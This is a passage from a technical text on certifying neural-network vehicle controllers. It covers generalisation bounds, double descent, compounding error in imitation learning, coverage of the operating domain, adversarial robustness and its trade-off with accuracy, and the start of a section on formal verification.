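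Later bounds try to take account of the particular network that training produced. Norm-based bounds use the sizes of the weight matrices, but Bazinet and colleagues describe them as generally vacuous and report that they sometimes rank networks in the wrong order. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do better. The analyst first fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights without looking at the data. Training then yields a distribution $Q$, and for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

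$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\widehat{\mathcal L}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training moved the distribution, and it replaces the $\ln k$ used above. With 50,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the square-root term adds 22 percentage points to the training error. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn at random from $Q$, not the single fixed network that a vehicle carries.

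Compression bounds apply to a single compressed network, not to the original. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, warns against reading too much into how tight these bounds are. In the bounds it examined, the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of training data, and most of the bound came from errors introduced by compression.

The tightest recent figures come from a different approach. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. They take the numbers in its last hidden layer and classify each example in the fifth part by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that layer. The error of the final network, trained on all the data, is at most the sum of three rates:

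- how often the neighbour vote is wrong
- how often the vote disagrees with the network trained on four parts
- how often that network disagrees with the final one.

Each rate also gets a small statistical margin. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting bound certified an error of at most 12.4% for one network and was within 8 percentage points of the measured test error for another. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best certified bound on the error was 44.6%.

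These bounds are much tighter than vacuous ones, but the method gets them by relying on held-out testing again. It scores the partial networks on examples they never saw, and it needs extra unlabelled data for the last disagreement rate. With 10,000 labelled test images, an ordinary test estimates the error to within a percentage point.

Göring and colleagues also apply a simpler version of the certificate to ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs for the ImageNet benchmark, and describe this as an extension to distribution shift. This version uses labelled examples from ImageNet-V2, so it doesn't show that performance carries over from the old set. None of these bounds shows that performance carries over to data from a new source, because they all assume that new data come from the same source as the data used for the certificate.

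### Random labels and double descent

A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made the failure of capacity-based bounds widely known. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. A network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted all the random labels and scored about 10% on the test images, which is chance. With the true labels and no measures against overfitting, the same architecture also fitted its training data perfectly, but it scored about 86% on the test images. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error is the same for both networks, so it must allow for a test error of about 90%.

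Classical statistics predicts that test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues showed that it can fall again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. In one experiment they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the width. Test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 neurons, before falling again. At the peak, the network had one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each image, just enough to fit them all. Later that year Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern networks. They varied the width of an 18-layer image classifier from 1 to 64 units on CIFAR-10, typically with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) recounts that the peak also appears as training time or dataset size varies,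 and that label noise makes it larger.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it as a solvable model. In the simplest version, with $n$ noisy examples and $p$ uncorrelated inputs of equal strength, the noise contributes

$$\sigma^2\frac{p}{n-p}\ \ (p<n),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{p-n}\ \ (p>n)$$

to the test error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples this is $9\sigma^2$ at 900 parameters, $10\sigma^2$ at 1,100 and only $0.11\sigma^2$ at 10,000. Near $p=n$ essentially one solution fits the data, and it needs huge coefficients to match the noise. With more parameters many solutions fit, and gradient descent from near zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. But small coefficients also shrink the real pattern. In this model the fit at 10,000 parameters misses 90% of the signal's variance, so the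 largest model can still be a poor one.

Recent work suggests that the double descent peak matters less in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the peak depends on using the parameter count as the measure of complexity, and that engineers should not expect it if they take ordinary precautions such as stopping training early. Göring and colleagues trace double descent to the final linear layer and find that the representation beneath it doesn't show the effect. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports that test error only fell as a one-layer network was widened, on training sets of 100 to 60,000 digit images. It also reports that ten neurons or fewer fitted every training set perfectly, which is hard to believe for 60,000 images.

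These results refute the rule that a larger network always overfits more, but they don't justify making a controller as large as possible. Most of the experiments concern image classification, and they measure average error, which is a poor guide to rare failures. The cruise network has only 1,821 parameters, few compared with the number of examples a simulator can supply. It is therefore probably smaller than the size at which test error would peak, if it peaks at all, and in that range widening a network can still make overfitting worse if the data are noisy. Overfitting also remains a practical problem when networks are trained against worst-case disturbances. A collision avoidance network trained on every state in its table, however, has no unseen states and is meant to memorise the whole table.

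### When the controller's actions change its inputs

All the guarantees so far assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but in a closed loop the inputs depend on the controller's earlier commands. A network that learns to drive from recordings of an expert sees only the states that the expert reached. If the car then drifts towards the edge of the lane, it enters states missing from the training data, where the network's next command is likely to be worse.

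Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can grow with the square of the time. Suppose the controller runs for $T$ steps and each step costs at most 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in states that the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these. Until its first mistake the controller is in such a state, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, every remaining step may go wrong. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

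$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\ \le\ T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\ =\ T^2\varepsilon .$$

One minute of cruise control is 600 steps. With a constant error rate of one in 10,000, the controller would average 0.06 mistakes a minute on recorded data, but the first sum allows an extra cost of up to 18 when the controller drives. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost grows quadratically in some problems, so no better analysis can rule out quadratic growth in general.

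Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), adds to the training data. The trained controller drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the controller reaches, and these examples join the training set for the next round. The benefit can be seen by supposing that the controller drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert drives for the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the two disagree at that step. The added cost is then at most $u$, the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over afterwards. Over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in states that the controller itself reaches. With $u=5$, the minute of cruise control has an expected extra cost of at most 0.3.

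Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space, using a linear controller that steered from a 25 by 19 pixel image. When they trained the controller only on the expert's laps, more data did not improve it, because the laps were all alike and never showed the kart recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The linear bound has conditions that matter for vehicles. If a single mistake is unrecoverable, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The proof that DAgger finds a good controller assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally lack. DAgger also requires letting a partly trained controller drive, which may be acceptable in a simulator but is dangerous on a road.

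A network imitating an expert almost never exactly matches a continuous command, such as a steering angle or acceleration, so counting every mismatch as a mistake would make nearly all its commands wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) instead measure the size of the error and prove that it can grow exponentially with time, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

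In a one-variable example, the plant is $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$, and the expert starts at $x=0$ and always commands zero. Every recorded state is $x=0$, so the data don't show how the command should change with $x$. A network that learned $u=0.2x+\delta$ has an error of only $\delta$ on the recordings. In use it produces $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+\delta$, and after 50 steps the deviation is about 1,160 times $\delta$. Commanding zero everywhere would have been safe here. The proof removes that safe option by using two possible plants, each with an expert whose commands would destabilise the other plant. The recordings don't show which plant the learner has, and no simple imitator can both copy the expert and keep the plant stable whichever of the two it is.

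The theorem covers controllers whose command is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, with or without added noise that doesn't depend on the state. Such controllers are attractive because they are easier to verify and predict, so the theorem implies a conflict between simplicity and performance. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two known ways to avoid this conflict.

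In action chunking, the network issues several commands at once, and the vehicle carries them all out before the network reads the sensors again. Sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the plant is stable without feedback. But eight commands at the cruise controller's rate last 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres without reacting to the car in front. The alternative is to add random noise to the expert's commands during recording, so that the data include corrections. This also works on plants that need feedback to stay stable, provided that the expert stabilises them, and the controller can remain smooth and memoryless. For plants that are unstable without feedback, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from undisturbed expert recordings can rule out exponential growth. The conflict therefore comes from the lack of corrections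 in the data, and recording them can remove it.

### Controllers fitted to a simulator

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of recovery examples because the controller practises in the states it reaches itself. Since this practice usually happens in a simulator, the controller may learn to depend on the simulator's errors. For example, if a simulator omits a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, a controller rewarded for keeping close to the car in front learns to brake at the last moment. On a real road, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, it loses 3 metres of gap before the brakes act. Training is more likely than chance to find behaviour that exploits such errors, because it searches for whatever earns reward, and exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics may earn a lot.

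A held-out test in the same simulator can't detect this. The generalisation gap may be zero there, and 3 billion runs without a failure would bound the failure rate only in simulation. Engineers often vary the simulator's masses, delays and sensor noise at random during training, so that the controller can't rely on any one value. This helps only with the quantities they thought to vary. Trials on the real vehicle are still necessary, and the $3/n$ rule then applies to a much smaller $n$.

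### Measuring how well data cover the operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects test data to cover a learned function's whole operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measure this coverage by dividing each input's range into bins and computing the share of all bin combinations that contain at least one test point. The empty combinations become new scenarios to run.

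For VerticalCAS, five inputs gave 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced these to 192,000 by holding the other aircraft's vertical rate fixed and ignoring the previous advisory. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or could not close the height difference in time, which left 76,416. Their existing data held 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.62% of the remaining combinations. (The scenarios behind the data had a different purpose, so low coverage is no surprise.)

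Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination seems too strong. VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, so this measure could reach 100% even if eight of them had never run. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable, because a faulty network might tell a pilot who is safely climbing away to turn back towards the other aircraft.

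Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a covered bin shows only that someone tested there. After one passed test, the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate within that bin is still 95%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 separately in each of the 76,416 combinations would take about 2.3 billion tests. The remaining evidence has to come from some form of proof, or from an argument that behaviour varies little within a bin.

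Other measures avoid bins but have their own weaknesses. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, includes any holes in the middle. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that it can also include conditions outside the true domain. They instead place a smooth bump around each data point and count a condition as inside the domain if the combined height of the bumps there exceeds a threshold. Measures that place a ball around each point depend heavily on the radius, and can exceed 100% coverage when balls overlap or extend beyond the domain.

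All of these methods struggle as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of five inputs into ten bins gives 100,000 combinations, and doing the same for 20 inputs gives $10^{20}$. Distance-based methods have the same problem because nearness becomes less meaningful as dimensions are added. In 20 dimensions, a box that holds a tenth of a cube's volume must span 89% of every side. Grouping related inputs and using physical limits reduce the number of combinations, but engineers must then show that the grouping hides nothing important. For a camera, they can count combinations of weather, lighting and road type, but two images from the same combination may still differ in millions of pixel values.

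## Robustness to changed inputs and conditions

Two camera images with the same weather, lighting and road type can still get different answers from a network. Researchers use the word "robustness" for tolerance of at least four kinds of change:

- the worst possible change within a small distance of a given input, such as the most harmful adjustment of up to 3% to every pixel
- natural corruption, such as rain on the lens, blur or random sensor noise
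- a shift to places or conditions missing from the training data
- an error in the engineers' model of the plant, or a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

Control engineers use margins to express how much a plant can differ from its model before the closed loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response to commands can grow, and the phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take, expressed as an angle. For example, suppose $x_t$ is the deviation from the target, the plant is $x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t$, and the controller commands $u_t=-kx_t$. Each step multiplies the deviation by $1-bk$, so it dies out if $bk$ lies between 0 and 2. If the model has $b=1$ and the engineer picks $k=0.5$, the loop stays stable until the real plant responds four times as strongly as modelled. A gain of $k=1.5$ also works on the plant as modelled. But if commands take effect one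 step late, the loop is stable only for $bk$ below 1, so the deviation grows when $k=1.5$.

A controller can be robust in one sense and fail in another. Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$ and every weight and bias in the network is zero. The command is then always zero, so sensor errors can't change it, but even the smallest gust leaves a deviation that grows by 10% a step. With images, a raindrop can turn a few hundred pixels from dark to light, and a guarantee that covers changes of up to 3% per pixel doesn't apply to changes that large. Conversely, a network that handles rain well could still misread an image after a change to one pixel. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard image in which turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green.

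### Attacks and certificates

Robustness to worst-case changes can be measured as the distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different decision, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius. An attack is a search for such an input. If it finds one at distance 0.02, the radius is at most 0.02, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. A certificate is a proof that no such input exists within some distance, so the radius is at least that large. Computing the exact radius is intractable for large networks, so engineers usually know only a lower and an upper limit.

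Most attacks reuse the machinery of training. Backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each input number as well as with each weight, and the attack then moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The attack changes every input number by $\varepsilon$, so it stays within $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single number. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps within the same limit. Tiny changes add up when there are many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 8/255 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.96. With five inputs and weights of the same size, the score moves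 by 0.0016.

A weak attack makes a network look safer than it is. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that later work showed many proposed defences to be ineffective. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It lies between certified accuracy, which is an underestimate, and the accuracy measured under attack, which is an overestimate.

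In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which measures robustness to natural corruptions by applying 15 kinds of corruption to photographs at five strengths each. The score is an average over these corruptions, so it doesn't guarantee performance in the worst case or under a corruption outside the set.

The simplest certificate combines the margin with the Lipschitz constant. If no score can change by more than $K$ per unit of distance, moving the input by $r$ lowers the correct score by at most $Kr$ and raises any other by at most $Kr$. The decision therefore holds for

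$$r < \frac{\text{margin}}{2K}.$$

Suppose a network scores "brake" at 2.0 and "don't brake" at 0.5, and each score changes by at most 0.1 per metre of measured gap. The decision then stays the same for any gap error below 7.5 metres, which is the certified radius. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses classifiers whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, so this radius is quick to calculate for every test input. For an ordinary network, a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$ makes the certified radius too small to be useful. The product bound for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network would make it about a thousand times too small.

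Randomised smoothing avoids the need to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. In the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it in 2019, the system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p_A$ above one half, no change with a straight-line ($\ell_2$) length below

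$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the input by $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. In the worst case this lowers the answer's probability from $\Phi(z)$ to $\Phi(z-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r=\sigma z$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, $z$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount produces a change of length about 55 times that amount, so the radius of 0.58 covers a uniform change of only about 0.01, or under 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The system also has to estimate $p_A$ from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p_A$ is above 0.997 with 95% confidence by the $3/n$ rule, and the radius is 0.69. A million copies in agreement would raise it only to 1.13. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius for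 a given $p_A$, but the noise hides detail that the network needs.

The guarantee applies to the vote, so the vehicle must run the vote too. A thousand evaluations every 0.1 seconds are easy for the cruise network but hard for a large image network. The vehicle must also use the same arithmetic as the analysis. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022) shows that storing numbers in fewer bits, as many embedded computers do, affects a network's robustness, and that a verifier that ignores the rounding can reach wrong conclusions.

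### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training is a common way to make a network robust. It minimises the loss on attacked inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to withstand the attack. Networks trained this way usually do worse on unperturbed inputs, and Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no training method could avoid this trade-off.

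In their task, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, $x_1$, equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ can be as small as $3/\sqrt d$, so each is nearly useless alone. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, averaging these weak inputs reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every input by 0.06 can shift the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03 when $y=+1$, and do the reverse when $y=-1$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The attack hardly affects $x_1$, because 0.06 is small compared with its value of +1 or −1.

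Every classifier for this task faces a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Without an attacker, cases with $x_1=+1$ and weak inputs centred on −0.03 arise only when the label is −1 and $x_1$ is wrong, which is 5% of the cases with that label. With an attacker, they arise from 95% of the cases with label +1. The classifier cannot distinguish the two sources, so answering +1 is correct for the 95% under attack but wrong for the 5% without an attacker. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 95/5 = 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. Unlimited training data would not change these limits. But robustness requires only a small loss of ordinary accuracy in this task, because a classifier that uses only $x_1$ scores 95% with or without the attacker.

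The proof applies only if an attack is strong enough to make one class look like the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the usual attacks are too weak to do this on four image datasets, once they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the usual limit on perturbations, $\varepsilon$, is 0.031. Across the four datasets, the separation ranged from 3 times $\varepsilon$ for photographs of house numbers to 36 times for a subset of ImageNet. When classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is right under every perturbation up to $r$, so perfect accuracy and robustness are compatible.

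This reply shows that the impossibility proof does not apply to those datasets, but not that a network can learn such a classifier. The classifier depends on the distance from an input to the whole class, including images that nobody has collected. Separation is also a weak property for photographs, since two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values.

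In a collision avoidance system, the classes are not separated, because two encounters a foot apart can have different best advisories. No classifier can therefore both match the ideal advisory everywhere and ignore a small error in measured distance. This conflict often matters little, because the two advisories have nearly equal scores at the boundary.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data. Their argument applies even to linear regression. Suppose the correct weights for two quantities are 1 and 0, and the data so far don't constrain either weight. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data starts with 0 for both. If a correct example is added in which both quantities equal 1, the weights must sum to 1, and the method sets each to a half. This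 brings the first weight closer to its correct value but moves the second further away. If the quantities have variances of 1 and 10 in ordinary use, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples, both weights would be right and the loss of accuracy would disappear.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite: adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were many. Both findings may hold, over different ranges of training set size. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, as data is added, the gap first grows and then closes if perturbations are small, but never closes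 if they are large enough to change the true answer.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, in which a standard network labels extra images and a second network is trained adversarially on both the original and the extra images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255 and half a million unlabelled images. TRADES, in the results below, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image.

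| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images also help standard training, so a fair comparison gives every method the same data. When standard and adversarial training both use the extra images, the gap between their accuracies on unperturbed images falls from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6. For TRADES, the gap falls from 11.2 to 6.7. Few of the images need human labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that training with 8,000 labels plus unlabelled images roughly matched the robust accuracy of the best fully supervised method of the time.

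Training can improve some kinds of robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, accuracy under such changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9% and ordinary accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. On handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues found that the training method TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7% and left ordinary accuracy at about 99.6%.

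Larger networks and datasets have since narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarially trained networks and reached 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, when the best ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. Their scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%. The team estimates that people would plateau at about the same level, because some perturbations change an image so much that its original label is no longer correct.

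A similar conflict appears when conditions change. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that networks often achieve high accuracy on a fixed source of data by relying on shortcuts that hold only for that data. For example, a network might learn to steer by green verges, which works in summer and fails in autumn. The proposed solution is to use features that cause the correct answer, since these stay predictive when surroundings change. Giving up the shortcut can still reduce accuracy on summer roads, so the engineer has to decide whether accuracy in summer or across seasons matters more.

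### Size and smoothness

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. For $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, a network with $p$ parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$K \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that the network fits the training data more closely than the noise level. It also assumes that the weights are not enormous and that the inputs spread out over all $d$ dimensions, as Gaussian data do. With about $n$ parameters, often enough to memorise the data, $K$ is at least about $\sqrt d$. The bound drops to about 1 only when $p$ reaches $nd$.

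For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, compared with about 2 for the networks behind the first table in this section, which have about 36 million parameters. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so robustness to small changes in images probably requires fewer parameters than these figures imply, but it plausibly still requires large networks.

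The theorem matters very little for a five-input controller. Increasing the number of parameters from $n$ to $nd$ would lower the bound by a factor of only $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. The theorem's main condition also fails, because the cruise network is too small to fit the label noise in the many examples a simulator can supply. If the labels come from a noiseless table, there is no noise to fit. The controller's smoothness then depends mostly on the control law it has to reproduce.

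Even for images, the theorem gives only a minimum size. It does not show that a large network will be smooth, and it does not apply if training stops before the network has fitted the noise.

### Overfitting to attacks

Stopping early is valuable in adversarial training. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that beyond a certain point, further training makes a network less robust on new images while its performance on attacked training images keeps improving. They call this robust overfitting. Stopping at the best point matched nearly all the gains claimed for newer training methods. Double descent still occurred as the networks grew, but it did not explain robust overfitting.

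A neural network can be much more robust on its training data than on new data. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93.5% of its training images but 43.5% of test images. A standard network's accuracy on unaltered images differed by only 6 percentage points between the two sets. Imposing smoothness through adversarial training therefore did not by itself prevent overfitting, although it does in linear classifiers.

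Researchers have since proposed several compatible causes. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* points to a shortage of data, and concludes that current methods fit robust classifiers well but struggle to make them generalise. In 2020 Wu and colleagues pointed to the shape of the loss. After adversarial training, small changes in the weights can raise the loss sharply, and training against such changes reduces the overfitting. In 2022 Dong and colleagues blamed the labels, since an attack changes an image while training keeps the original label at full confidence.

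Standard remedies for overfitting sometimes improve robustness. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Adding it to TRADES on photographs of house numbers raised accuracy under attack on test images from 54.4% to 62.4% and cut the accuracy gap between training and test images from 33 points to 8. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout made almost no difference to robustness.

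### Robots and simulated driving

Whether a few points of accuracy matter to a vehicle depends on when the errors occur. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this on a small wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures that start and stop the robot. A second maps 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movements.

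Adversarial training of the gesture network lowered accuracy on held-out images from 98.4% with standard training to 92.8% at $\varepsilon$ of one brightness step and 71.9% at two steps. Over seven scenarios, the robot misread gestures twice with standard training and also twice at one step, despite the loss of nearly 6 points in image accuracy. At two steps, it misread gestures 18 times.

Researchers trained a robot's movement network to obey a rule against driving forward when an object is within 20 centimetres ahead. The loosest version required three adjacent laser readings to detect the object, a stricter one required a single reading, and the strictest also covered a wider range of surroundings. The standard network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack made it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. Networks trained on the three versions of the rule, from loosest to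 strictest, were immune to such attacks and completed 5, 4 and 0 scenarios respectively. The first two failed only while the robot was driving forward, near the edge of the situations that the rule covers.

These results are weaker evidence for an unavoidable conflict than the paper's title suggests. The strictest movement network reached only 57% accuracy on its training data, and the gesture network at two brightness steps withstood attacks on only 32.5% of its training images, about what guessing among three gestures would give, so neither network had learned its task. Only the last few layers of the gesture network were free to change. The paper's theorem that the errors fall outside the protected region assumes that the training loss stays above the safety threshold, which is close to assuming the conflict.

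Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, repeated the gesture task with all layers trainable, larger networks and newer training methods. The best standard network reached 94.1% accuracy on newly collected images but close to zero under attack. The largest network, with 304 million parameters, reached 88.9% on the new images when trained against perturbations of both images and weights, and it withstood attacks on 89.7% of validation images. With standard training, the same network reached only 85.9% on the new images, so for this network robustness came with higher accuracy.

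Several smaller networks had an accuracy of about 41.7% after heavy adversarial training. "Idle" gestures make up 41.4% of the new images, so these networks had probably learned to classify every image as "idle". A network that does this is useless, even though attacks cannot change its output.

In the same study, networks steered a simulated car from camera images. The training data came from summer and winter, and each network drove 200 test runs in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night. Most standard networks completed all the summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None drove safely after heavy adversarial training, although a larger network and a vision transformer did better than the baseline. Adversarial training made the networks more robust to tiny pixel changes, but it also made their driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

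Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary performance still outweighs the benefit of robustness. However, their driving test counts crashes without an attacker, so it measures the loss of performance but not the protection against attacks. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do.

Controllers that take a few measured quantities as input may be more robust than those that take images. In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to reinforcement learning for changes in a controller's action caused by small changes in the measured state. In simulation, controllers trained this way were harder to attack, and in several tasks they also performed better without an attacker.

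### Smooth commands and fast responses

A low Lipschitz constant limits how strongly a controller can react to sensor noise, but also how strongly it can react to a real deviation. In the plant $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ with $u_t=-kx_t$, the gain $k$ is the controller's Lipschitz constant. With a new command every 0.1 seconds, removing 95% of a deviation takes 2.9 seconds at $k=0.1$ and 0.5 seconds at $k=0.5$.

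Random sensor errors with a standard deviation of 1 make the plant's deviation fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.23 at the lower gain and 0.58 at the higher one. Random pushes of the same size on the plant show the opposite pattern, with a standard deviation of 2.3 at the lower gain and 1.15 at the higher one. The best gain therefore depends on whether sensor noise or outside disturbance is larger, for a hand-written control law as much as for a neural network. Averaging the sensor readings over time reduces the noise but adds lag, which reduces phase margin.

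An unstable plant limits how smooth a stabilising controller can be. In the system $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u(x_t)$, where the controller $u$ is any function with Lipschitz constant $K$, two runs a distance $D$ apart will be at least $(1.1-K)D$ apart after one step. If $K$ is below 0.1, they keep separating, so no such controller can bring both to the target. An engineer who caps the Lipschitz constant to get a larger certified radius therefore has to check the cap against the plant, because a cap that is too low rules out every stabilising controller of this form, regardless of the network's size or the amount of training data.

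## Proving properties of a network for every input

A certified radius covers the neighbourhood of a single input. Most safety requirements cover a whole range of situations, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. To prove such a requirement, an engineer states it as a *verification query*. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a condition $\psi$ on the output, the query asks whether

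$$\forall x\in X:\quad \psi(f(x)).$$

A verifier is a program that answers this question by searching for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output breaks the condition. A counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. The verifier proves the property by ruling out every possible counterexample.

A *sound* verifier never proves a false property, and a *complete* one can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods, which sometimes reach no conclusion, can handle larger networks than complete ones.

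### Bounding a small network

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x),$$

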